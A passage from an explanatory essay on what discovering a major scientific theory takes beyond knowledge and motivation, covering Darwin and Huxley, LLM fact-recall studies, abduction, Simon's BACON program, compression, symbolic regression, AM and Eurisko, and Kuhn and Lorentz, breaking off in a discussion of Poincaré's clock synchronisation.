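# What producing a major scientific theory takes beyond knowledge and motivation, and whether machines can supply it

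## What counts as a major theory, and why knowledge and motivation may not be enough

A major scientific theory explains many separate facts by a few new principles or concepts. Examples are natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace put forward in 1858, and Albert Einstein's general relativity of 1915. Philosophers, historians and psychologists have long studied how people arrive at such theories. AI researchers have joined them more recently, some because they want to build machines that can do the same. Producing such a theory takes knowledge of the relevant facts and the motivation to explain them, but these do not seem to be enough. In several of the best-known cases, several people had the facts and wanted the answer, but only one or two found it.

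In *On the Reception of the Origin of Species* (1887), the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, an ally of Darwin, recalled that he and his contemporaries had looked for a hypothesis about the origin of species that relied only on causes known to be at work, and could not find one. The facts of variation, the struggle for existence and adaptation were "notorious enough", he wrote, but nobody in his circle suspected that they led to the answer. When he grasped Darwin's idea, he thought, "How extremely stupid of me not to have thought of that!" The philosopher William Whewell had listed ways in which new species might appear: from parents of another species, without parents, out of some embryonic substance, or straight from the ground. Huxley pointed out that the list had no place for selection acting on the ordinary differences between individuals. In physics, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré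 similarly had much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein.

In his memoir, written nearly thirty years after the event, Huxley also supposed that most of his contemporaries had turned away from an argument that seemed endless and gone back to gathering facts. Darwin, by contrast, had brooded over the question for many years. Some of the difference may therefore have been persistence, which is a kind of motivation.

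Sociologists have a more general reason to doubt that a major theory takes anything beyond knowledge and motivation. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observed that people working independently have made similar discoveries thousands of times. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases in 1922. Such cases suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once a culture has the right knowledge and tools and enough investigators are working on the problem. Natural selection fits this pattern, since Darwin and Wallace both discovered it. But even if someone was bound to discover it, that doesn't explain why Darwin and Wallace did and Huxley and the geologist Charles Lyell did not. The 1922 list also mixes discoveries with inventions, so it is weak evidence of how often more than one person arrives at the largest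 theories.

The same puzzle now arises for machines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why AI models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection leading to a discovery, when a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would have noticed some. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the question and reported that Patel had received no good answers. But by December 2026 AI systems had settled famous open problems in mathematics, so they can clearly find new things. Whether any of them has produced a major theory is a separate question that depends on what counts as a theory.

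### Facts, laws, predictions, proofs and theories

A scientific theory is a well-substantiated explanation that can incorporate facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses, according to *Definitions of Fact, Theory, and Law in Scientific Work*, a glossary from the US National Center for Science Education. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "theory" as a guess. A major theory must also introduce new principles or concepts and explain facts that had seemed unrelated.

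A fact is an observation that investigators have confirmed repeatedly, for example that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Isaac Newton's theory of gravity implies. An empirical law describes a regularity without explaining it. Johannes Kepler's third law holds that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, and Kepler stated this decades before Newton explained why. A prediction is a claim about an observation nobody has yet made, such as Einstein's claim that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by a certain angle. A proof shows that a statement follows from given premises. Euclid, for example, proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

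General relativity is different from all of these things, though it has produced or absorbed each of them. It treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and from that idea and a few accompanying principles physicists can derive Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. A program that fits a formula to planetary data has found a law, and one that settles a conjecture has found a proof. Either may be a great achievement without being a theory. The distinctions are not perfectly sharp, since a difficult proof can require a new concept, and some of the disagreement about what AI has achieved is about borderline cases.

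### Knowledge and motivation in people and machines

A person's knowledge is the facts, concepts and techniques they have learned. The machines considered here are mostly large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train to predict text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called "weights", to reduce its mistakes on billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers then train the model further to give answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can verify. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. An LLM's knowledge is what its weights store, together with anything it can look up.

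Motivation means having goals and curiosity, which people feel. A machine's motivation is the reward used to train it, or a goal that a user types in and the surrounding software keeps it working towards. Some researchers add artificial curiosity, which is a reward for learning something new. We can leave aside whether the machine feels anything, because what matters for discovery is that something directs its effort.

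Having information is different from being able to use it. Psychologists demonstrated this with Karl Duncker's problem, in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave people a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, about 10% of participants solved the problem unaided, 30% solved it after reading the story, and 75–92% solved it when also given a hint that the story might help. Most of those who failed without the hint evidently had what they needed in memory but did not notice that it applied. Huxley complained of much the same failure in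 himself, though nobody could have given him the hint.

LLMs show a comparable gap even with single facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one of two prompts that restore the original passage. It *knows* the fact only if it can answer all four plain questions about it, two from each direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). For each prompt or question, the model must be correct in more than half of repeated attempts.

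Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. The definitions explain some of that gap, since it is easier to pass one test out of two than four out of four, but not all of it. When the models only had to pick an answer from a list, they did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, but when they had to produce the answer themselves, they did worse on the reversed questions. When allowed to reason first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know.

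Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied how such gaps arise. They followed two smaller open models through training, looking at facts that a model could already retrieve in one format, such as an open question. Once the model had become competent at another format, such as true-or-false statements, they checked whether the same fact was available there too. It was not in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, and the larger of the two models did no better (50.3%). In a separate experiment on other models, they found small sets of internal components whose removal damaged one fact in one format but left it mostly intact in the others. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a related result for three LLMs. A method that reads a model's internal state ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any method based on its outputs, with an average relative gap of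 40%.

These experiments all concern isolated facts, but a theorist has to see that many facts bear on one question. The difficulty seems likely to grow with the number of facts, though none of these studies measured that. Extra reasoning helped, which suggests that more effort can solve part of the problem.

Similarly, someone can be motivated to reach a goal without knowing which sub-goals serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes means-ends analysis, a standard strategy in which the solver identifies a difference between the present situation and the desired one and looks for an operation that reduces it. A traveller in London who wants to be in Rome can do this easily, since the difference is distance and a flight reduces it. Huxley's contemporaries could state what they wanted fairly precisely, but they had no way to measure how far they were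 from it, so they could not tell whether another fossil collection, breeding experiment or map of where species live would bring them closer.

An AI system asked to explain dark matter is in much the same position. Training that rewards correct answers gives limited help with a question nobody has answered, although a program can still score how well a proposed explanation fits existing data. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) calls a related difficulty the problem of intent: Einstein had no stated conjecture to prove and was trying to build a predictive model of reality.

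### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided reasoning into three kinds, which he illustrated with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white (the rule) and a handful came from that bag (the case), then the handful is white (the result). This is deduction, in which true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion.

Now suppose nobody knows what the bag contains. Someone draws a handful, sees that every bean in it is white, and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white. This is induction, inferring a general rule from observed cases, and the next bean may prove the rule wrong. Finally, suppose someone finds a handful of white beans on a table, notices that one of the bags nearby holds only white beans, and guesses that the handful came from that bag. This is abduction, proposing a hypothesis because it would explain a puzzling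 fact. It is the riskiest of the three inferences, since the beans may have come from somewhere else.

Abduction seems to be the kind of reasoning that produces theories, and Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that LLMs lack it. The bean example makes abduction look easier than it is, because the right bag was already in the room. The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani distinguishes selective abduction, in which a doctor picks a diagnosis from the known diseases, from creative abduction, in which medical researchers come up with the idea of a new disease. Whewell's list of possible origins for species would have supported only selective abduction, and the right answer was not on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether the two kinds are sharply distinct or differ only by degree. If they differ by degree, a machine that is good at picking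 hypotheses and modifying them slightly might get further than the distinction alone suggests.

### How people find a theory and how they justify it

Early writers on scientific method did not separate finding a theory from defending it. Francis Bacon and Newton each described procedures that were supposed to lead to new knowledge and, by the same steps, show that it was sound. In the nineteenth century, more scientists came to judge a hypothesis by testing its consequences, so its origin mattered much less. In 1840, Whewell separated the "happy thought" that begins a discovery from developing it and from testing it. He thought that "no maxims can be given which inevitably lead to discovery", but he also held that the thought comes only to a prepared mind, as a spark fires only a gun already loaded and pointed.

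Philosophers usually associate the modern form of the distinction with Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 separated the context of discovery from the context of justification. Huxley, for example, complained that Darwin's theory of natural selection would stand on an insecure foundation until breeders had produced varieties that were more or less infertile with one another. His objection concerns justification, and it has the same force however Darwin came to the idea.

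Karl Popper drew the distinction sharply in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in 1934. He wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". He thought logic deals with whether a statement is testable, whether it contradicts other statements and whether anyone can justify it. Popper denied that there is a logic of finding theories, but not that finding them has causes, that some people are better at it than others, or that a machine might do it.

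His view nevertheless kept most philosophers away from the subject for decades. Norwood Russell Hanson, an early exception, argued in 1958 that discovery has its own logical pattern. In this pattern, someone finds a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, and so has reason to work on hypotheses of that type. Critics replied that too many hypotheses pass this test. They also pointed out that the hypothesis already appears in the second step, so the pattern describes how someone judges an idea to be promising but not how anyone comes up with it.

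Interest in discovery grew from the 1970s, when Herbert Simon and others began to treat it as problem solving that a computer could imitate. Nickles (1998), in *Discovery, logic of*, also credits historians, who were finding out how scientists had reached their results. Nickles reports that by the 1980s and 1990s some philosophers again accepted discovery as a legitimate topic. Those who took it up mostly agreed with Popper that no mechanical recipe guarantees a good theory, but they held that some ways of looking for one are better than others, and that researchers can study them.

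### What else it may take

These studies have produced at least six proposals about what a discoverer needs besides facts and drive, and several of them are compatible. One is a good search method, meaning rules of thumb for getting quickly through an enormous number of possible hypotheses. Another is a change of concepts, because the terms people use to state a problem can prevent them from solving it. A related proposal is the invention of principles that neither data nor logic would supply, such as Einstein's equivalence of gravity and acceleration. Some think the hard part comes earlier, in choosing a question worth years of work. Others think the achievement lies in finding one explanation that fits many kinds of evidence together, including kinds its inventor did not have in mind. On the most social account, the individual theorist depends on a community that criticises and passes on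 ideas, and on instruments that make the decisive observations possible.

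## The view that theory-making is search

A good search method is the least mysterious of these proposals, because people already use such methods on ordinary problems. Its best-known defender was Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped found AI research. In 1958 he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw proposed that creative thinking uses the same processes as everyday problem solving. On this view, creative people differ mainly in taking on vaguer problems and sticking with them for longer. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (1983), Bradshaw, Langley and Simon described creativity as "problem solving writ large". They complained that words like "incubation" and "intuition" only label much of the work as happening outside awareness, without explaining it.

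Simon's group tested the idea by writing programs. They gave each program the kind of data a past scientist had and some general rules for finding patterns, then checked whether it reached the scientist's result. A success would show that the step from data to law needs nothing beyond such rules, though it would not show that the scientist had reasoned in the same way.

### Problem spaces, operators and heuristics

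In *The Search for Regularity*, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) define a *problem space* by the states from which a search can start and the *operators* that turn one state into another. In a sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles, each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and the only operator is to slide a tile into the gap. The solver also needs a test for the solution and a way to choose the next move. About ten trillion arrangements are reachable, too many for a person to try them all, so people use *heuristics*, rules of thumb such as completing the top row first, which save a great deal of work but can fail.

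*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) distinguishes strong methods, which depend on detailed knowledge of a subject, from weak ones, which work almost anywhere but less efficiently. An engineer calculating the load on a beam uses a strong method. Trial and error and means-ends analysis are weak methods. Nobody has a strong method for a subject that is new to everyone, so on this account the greatest discoveries should look like the work of beginners, full of false starts and backtracking, which Simon and colleagues found "understandable, if ironic".

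They conceded that a scientist's goal is often much vaguer than a puzzle-solver's. Darwin's goal, for example, was little more specific than to find some way to order the data on living things and fossils. They replied that people break a large problem into smaller ones, which may be no different in kind from puzzles.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

The group's best-known program was BACON, which went through several versions from the late 1970s. Its name honours Francis Bacon, who wanted science to work upwards from observations. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three rules with which it relates two quantities, X and Y:

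- If X increases as Y increases, compute the ratio X/Y.
- If X increases as Y decreases, compute the product XY.
- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every case, propose that it always has that value.

The program applies these rules to the terms it has computed as well as to the original measurements, so it can form ratios of products, products of ratios and so on. In the language of search, the starting state is the pair of measured quantities, the operators are multiplication and division, and the test is whether a term is constant.

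Simon and colleagues gave BACON each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and its orbital period, P. Here are the rounded figures for five of the six planets in their table, with D in units of the Earth's distance and P in days.

| Planet | D | P | D/P × 1,000 | D²/P × 1,000 | D³/P² × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 87.96 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.50 |
| Venus | 0.722 | 224.23 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 7.50 |
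| Earth | 1.000 | 365.26 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 687.58 | 2.22 | 3.38 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.49 | 1.20 | 6.25 | 7.50 |

P increases with D, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them and gets D²/P. That term rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, and BACON reaches it in three steps.

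The numbers fit the law a little too closely. Five of the six rows in the full table come to 7.500 when worked out to four figures, while the Earth's comes to 7.496, so the group may have calculated some entries from the law. But the law does hold for modern measurements. *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) lists periods and distances that give 7.496 for Mercury, Venus and the Earth and 7.495 for Mars. The close fit matters mostly because this version of BACON could ignore only small errors in its data.

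The search is also very short. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program and counted only ten relations that a run just long enough to find Kepler's law could reach. A program that tried all ten blindly would also have found the law, so the example is better evidence that the law is simple than that the heuristics are powerful.

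People can do the same thing. Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 participants the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers were (*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 1990). Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Records of the participants' reasoning showed that they mainly tried one function after another, using heuristics much like BACON's. The records also helped explain why some succeeded and others failed. Finding this relation in two columns of figures is evidently within ordinary ability, though most of the participants missed it.

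### Programs that introduce new quantities

Kepler's law only combines quantities that someone has already measured. BACON could also introduce a quantity that nobody had measured, which looks more like theorising. In one test, the program received the names of five blocks, A to E, and their accelerations when a stretched spring pulled pairs of them together. When A was the first block, the ratio of the two accelerations was 1.20 with B, 0.80 with C, 1.60 with D and 1.80 with E. BACON assigned these numbers to B, C, D and E as a new property.

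So far the property only restates the measurements. But when B was the first block, the ratios for C, D and E were 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50, and dividing each ratio by the number already assigned to its block gave 0.833 every time. The definition did not guarantee this. Physicists call the new property inertial mass, and one number for each block now predicts the result for every pair.

BACON found specific heat in a similar way. When someone mixes hot water with cold mercury, the final temperature depends on the substances as well as their amounts. Experimenters in the early eighteenth century were confused because mercury, though much heavier, affected the result less than an equal volume of water did. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black cleared this up by giving each substance its own specific heat. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, he used measurements that were some 25 to 35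 years old and had appeared in a standard textbook. BACON gave each substance the same kind of number, with 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. Here too, many people had the facts and one person found the answer, by taking a step that a short program can also take.

None of these results is a major theory. Simon and colleagues argued that the difference between describing and explaining is a matter of degree, and that a law containing a quantity such as mass already explains something. From data on chemical reactions, BACON worked out that water contains two units of hydrogen to one of oxygen. Simon and colleagues acknowledged that this did not amount to discovering the atomic theory, but found it "not easy to specify what is missing".

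Langley and colleagues tried to get closer with other programs. DALTON searches for models of how particles combine in a reaction, trying simple ones first and requiring that no particle appears or vanishes. STAHL infers what substances consist of, and it reproduced reasoning that led chemists to phlogiston, a supposed ingredient of everything that burns. Phlogiston does not exist, so a faithful model of discovery can also reproduce a mistake. Kulkarni and Simon's program KEKADA extended the approach to choosing experiments. It modelled Hans Krebs's work on the substance ornithine, which led him to the urea cycle.

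### Theories as compression

A search needs some way of telling a good candidate from a bad one. BACON's test, whether a term is constant, suits simple laws. A more general test is how much a theory shortens the description of the data. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned this into the principle of *minimum description length*, which says to choose the theory that minimises

L(theory) + L(data given the theory),

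where L is length, usually in bits. The first term penalises complicated theories. The second penalises inaccurate ones, because whatever a theory gets wrong has to be written out separately.

Suppose you want to send a colleague the periods of six planets, in years and to three figures, and the colleague already has the planets' distances. The simplest way is to list the periods, which takes 18 digits. You could instead send a formula and correct any period it gets wrong. For simplicity, each digit, letter or sign counts as one character.

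| What you send | Formula | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list alone | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| P = D | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| P² = D³ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A curve made to pass through all six points | more than 18 | 0 | more than 18 |

The formula P = D is short but correct only for the Earth, so it saves nothing. The curve fits every planet but needs six coefficients. Kepler's law is both short and accurate. Its advantage would grow with more planets, since a list of a hundred periods would take 300 digits and the law would still take five characters. In real applications, researchers measure the lengths in bits and must first choose a language for writing theories. This choice affects the result when there are few data.

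Compression helps with one objection to BACON. The first version worked on three imaginary planets with distances (D) of 1, 4 and 9 and periods (P) of 1, 8 and 27. The historian of science Albrecht Heeffer pointed out that P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10 fits these figures equally well. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, he calls this formula simpler than Kepler's and suspects that the programmers set up the rules to find the answer they wanted. His formula is longer than Kepler's, though, and it gives Mercury a negative period. But his suspicion has some basis. With only three planets, the list "1, 8, 27" is shorter than either formula, so strict compression would give no reason to adopt a law.

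A short formula can also be wrong. The eighteenth-century Titius–Bode rule gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, as 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It works well as far as Uranus if one counts the dwarf planet Ceres, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 when the real figure is about 30.

Heeffer's best example comes from optics. In the second century, Ptolemy recorded how light bends when it passes from air into water. For incoming angles of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, he gave refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The gaps between these are 7.5, 7 and 6.5, and they keep shrinking by exactly half a degree each time to the end of the table. The true law involves the sines of the angles and gives no such pattern. Heeffer thinks the figures follow an old astronomical practice of building tables from steadily shrinking steps. A program looking for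 the shortest description of Ptolemy's table would have found the rule someone used to tidy it rather than the law of refraction.

So compression is a good test only when the data are a fair record of nature. It also doesn't show how to find the short theory, and critics dispute that Einstein arrived at general relativity by compressing data. The idea has still influenced AI, where Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed giving machines a form of curiosity by rewarding them for improving their compression.

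### Symbolic regression

The modern descendant of BACON is *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula that a person has chosen, while symbolic regression also looks for the formula's form. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University applied it to simple mechanical systems such as pendulums. According to *#23*, an item in Discover magazine, a camera fed measurements to their program, which tried millions of expressions, kept the best and varied them at random. The program recovered known laws of mechanics. Schmidt and Lipson said it needed no prior knowledge of physics, but Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed in 2012 that its method of scoring formulas already contained Newton's second law.

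Later methods also narrow the search in advance. SINDy, which Steven Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts with a library of possible terms chosen by the user and finds the few needed to describe how a system changes. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a neural network on simulations of dark matter and then used symbolic regression to turn part of it into a formula. The new formula uses nearby matter to predict how concentrated a clump of dark matter is, and it was more accurate than the network on unfamiliar cases. In 2025 Christopher Mower and Haitham Bou-Ammar used a language model to choose SINDy's library and settings, which a human expert had previously done.

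BACON's rules are not entirely obsolete. Miller and Banerjee compared their rebuilt version with PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, on small sets of noisy data. On 27 measurements that followed the ideal gas law, BACON's formula was about ten times closer to the true values than PySR's. PySR found the correct form of Ohm's law only when the data had no noise, but it did better on larger problems. The criterion for success was generous, since BACON passed if any of its settings produced the right law.

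### The objection that the programmers chose the variables

All these programs start from quantities that someone has picked out for them. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter criticised this in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992), using BACON as a leading example. They argued that thinking begins by organising a chaotic situation into a mental representation, and that a program given a hand-made representation skips that stage. They also rejected the defence that a separate part of the mind prepares representations and passes them on, because they thought perceiving a situation and reasoning about it could not be separated even in principle.

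Kepler's case shows why the objection is strong. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded where the planets appeared in the sky, as seen from a moving Earth. To work out their distances from the Sun, someone first had to accept that the planets go round the Sun and find the shapes of their orbits. Someone also had to suspect that average distance and period were related, and that the planets' sizes, colours and number did not matter. Most of this work has to be done before anyone can draw up a table with just two columns, one for distance and one for period.

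Kepler himself searched elsewhere for much of his career. Heeffer describes how he tried to fit the orbits to a nest of regular solids and, in 1599, to musical ratios, which put Jupiter at 4.745 when his own earlier figure was 5.246. He had the data behind the third law for seventeen years before he found it. Kepler wrote that the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a faulty calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May. Heeffer concludes that he did not get the law by generalising from data, while Bradshaw and colleagues called it "a product of pure Baconian induction". Both claims go further than the evidence, because Kepler left no account of how he reached the law.

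Heeffer criticizes BACON, not search itself. In Kepler's earlier work on refraction, he finds eleven hypotheses, each a ratio between lines in a diagram, which Kepler tested and rejected one after another. Kepler overlooked the right ratio, which was available in the same diagram. Heeffer wrote a program that generates such ratios, and with one added restriction it produces only nine simple candidates. He thinks that Snell and Descartes, who later found the law, started from Kepler's diagram. On this account, Kepler did search, and his diagram gave his successors a small space to search in.

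Simon and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 1981. Until a program discovered something important and wholly new, they wrote, people could always claim that its programmers had given it the necessary knowledge. They thought no formal procedure could settle the matter, and that the best anyone could do was inspect the program for assumptions tailored to the answer. They judged BACON "reasonably free" of such assumptions. They could point to rules that never mention planets or gases, and to Langley's report in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (1979) that the program could identify and ignore irrelevant variables.

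These replies work better for some laws than for others. Bradshaw and colleagues said they developed BACON mainly on Kepler's, Ohm's and Snell's laws, and did not build it with Black's law in mind. Black's law is therefore the fairer test, and Kepler's, the famous one, is weaker evidence. Discarding an irrelevant column of data is also easier than thinking of the relevant one. The group never tried to explain where a scientist's framing of a problem comes from, and instead took it from the historical record as part of the starting conditions.

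More recent work has partly met both demands. Cranmer and colleagues' dark matter formula was new, although people had chosen the simulations and designed the network with a simple formula in mind. AI-Newton, a program that Fang and colleagues described in 2025, was given positions, times and the settings of 46 simulated mechanics experiments, but no concept of mass, force or energy. It introduced quantities corresponding to these and recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. Its designers still decided what to measure and how concepts could combine. Hofstadter never held that machines could not discover things, and *A computational model of scientific discovery in a very simple world* (Lara-Dammer, Hofstadter and Goldstone, 2019) presents the three researchers' own discovery program, which is meant to be psychologically realistic.

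A defender of Simon can also say that choosing the variables is a search too, in a larger space. The problem is then to find operators and heuristics for that space, and Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, spent years on a version of it.

### AM and Eurisko

Lenat's program AM looked for interesting concepts in mathematics and had no data to fit. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how it started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics. One heuristic narrows a concept if examples are too easy to find and broadens it if they are too hard to find. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how promising it seemed, and worked on the one with the highest score. In about an hour it had arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic and prime numbers, and had conjectured that every number factorises into primes in only one way and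 that every even number is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It also reached numbers with unusually many divisors for their size, which seemed to be a new topic until it turned out that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them.

AM then stopped making much progress, and many of its later concepts were useless, such as an operation that checks whether two things are equal and puts the answer, true or false, into a set. Lenat's first explanation was that AM had no heuristics for the subjects it had just opened up. *The Nature of Heuristics* describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight", and a rule drawn from experience with sets may be of little use with prime numbers. Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, a program that treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. He tried it in eight areas, including the design of fleets for a naval war game.

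Lenat found learning new heuristics much harder than he had expected. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, he and Brown traced both the early success and the later trouble to the way the programs represented concepts. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and invented new ones largely by making small changes to the code. For example, its test for whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then does the same with the rest. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a test that checks only whether the lists are the same length, which is very nearly the idea of number.

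This worked because Lisp is closely related to the mathematics of lists and functions, so a small change in the code often produces another meaningful concept. In most languages and most subjects, a random edit produces nonsense. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded that discovery programs in general need a close match between the form of their representations and what they mean. He also observed that the "automated super-mathematicians" people had expected after AM never appeared.

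Lisp suited AM's search through elementary mathematics more or less by luck, but it did not suit a search for new heuristics. AM's heuristics were long pieces of Lisp, and changing a line or two usually broke them. Eurisko made progress only after Lenat devised a new language in which a small edit to a heuristic usually produced another sensible heuristic.

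## The view that new concepts are needed

When Eurisko got stuck, Lenat gave it a new language to search in, something the program could not have done for itself. Some philosophers and historians think a major theory requires this kind of *conceptual reframing*, in which the discoverer changes the concepts people use to state a problem. Someone who keeps the old concepts may search skilfully for years and still fail, because those concepts cannot express the answer. Whewell's list of origins for species, which left out selection, is an example.

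Most cases are poor tests of this view, because the discoverer usually had new data or equations as well as new concepts. Special relativity is a better test, because Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein had nearly the same equations but differed over what one of the quantities meant.

### Puzzles, anomalies and crises

The American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known version of the view in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He held that scientists spend most of their time on *normal science*, which he compared to solving puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that people doing a crossword expect a fair chance of finishing it using familiar methods. Scientists learn what good problems and solutions look like from a *paradigm*. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an admired piece of work that later researchers take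 as their model, such as Newton's *Principia*. Kuhn also used the word more broadly for everything a field takes for granted, including its theories, instruments and values.

An *anomaly* is a result that does not fit the accepted theory. Scientists usually set anomalies aside, and Kuhn thought they were often right to. For sixty years, Newton's theory seemed to give only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's theory predicted, and that discrepancy was resolved only when Einstein replaced the theory. Astronomers could not have told from the discrepancies alone which one required a new theory.

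Sometimes anomalies pile up until researchers lose confidence in the paradigm. Kuhn called this a *crisis*. Researchers then propose many competing repairs, and the rules of normal research loosen. A *scientific revolution*, or paradigm shift, occurs if a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn thought that no rule forces scientists to make this change, and that one person may see a refutation where another sees a puzzle. He gave Lorentz and Einstein as an example. Both knew that nobody had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium supposed to carry light. Lorentz tried to explain this within the existing theories, while Einstein took it as a reason to replace them.

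Kuhn also argued that a revolution changes the meaning of old words. Newton's "mass" is conserved, for example, while Einstein's can turn into energy. Kuhn therefore disagreed with most physicists, who regard Newton's theory as a special case of Einstein's because the two give practically the same results at low speeds. He thought relativity was an especially clear revolution because it added no new objects or concepts and only changed the ones physicists already had. His point about meaning seems right, but its consequences are limited, because physicists can and do compare the two theories' predictions for the same experiment.

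Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, made the related claim that observation is "theory-laden". He imagined Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Tycho thought the Sun moved round the Earth, and Kepler thought the Earth moved. Hanson granted that the same light reaches their eyes and that both are aware of a bright disc above the horizon. But he held that seeing also includes how a person organises what is in front of them, so in another sense they see different things.

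Critics reply that Hanson fails to distinguish what the eye takes in from how a person interprets it. Kepler's career partly supports them, since he worked out his laws from Tycho's measurements without accepting Tycho's astronomy. Hanson's example of the amoeba is more convincing. One biologist classes the amoeba with single cells, such as liver cells, and another classes it with whole animals, because it eats, excretes and moves. They can agree on every detail of what is under the microscope and still disagree about which questions are worth asking and which data are relevant to them.

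Neither man explained how anyone comes up with a new concept. Kuhn suspected that this step might remain inscrutable for good.

### Three readings of one formula

Lorentz wanted to explain why optical experiments never revealed the Earth's motion through the ether. He assumed that Maxwell's equations for electricity, magnetism and light held only for someone at rest in the ether, which made moving objects very hard to deal with. As Norton (2004), in *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics*, explains, Lorentz found a way round this. He could take a solution for a system at rest, distort it in a particular way, and get a solution for the same system in motion. In the version he published in 1895, part of the distortion was to replace the time t with

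t′ = t − vx/c²,

where v is the system's speed through the ether, x is a position along the direction of motion and c is the speed of light. He called t′ the "local time" because it varies from place to place. In 1904 he extended the method to any speed below that of light. Apart from a scale factor that he left open and Poincaré settled in 1905, his equations for position and time were the modern ones:

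x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Lorentz thought that t was the true time and that t′, the local time, was mainly an aid to calculation, though he gave it some physical meaning. According to *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (Giacomini, 2025), Lorentz's 1904 theory implied that vibrating electrical systems slow down when they move, so a clock made from one would follow the local time. But he did not extend this to every possible clock, and he still regarded the time of the ether as the true time.

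Poincaré went further in 1900, when he asked what moving observers would find if they set their clocks by light signals. Suppose that two clocks a distance x apart travel through the ether at speed v, one behind the other. The observer at the rear clock sends a flash to the front one, the observer there sends it back, and both assume that the light took equally long each way. In the ether it did not. On the way out, the light was chasing a clock that moved away from it, which took x/(c − v). On the way back it met a clock coming towards it, which took only x/(c + v). The observers therefore set the front clock behind the true time by half the difference:

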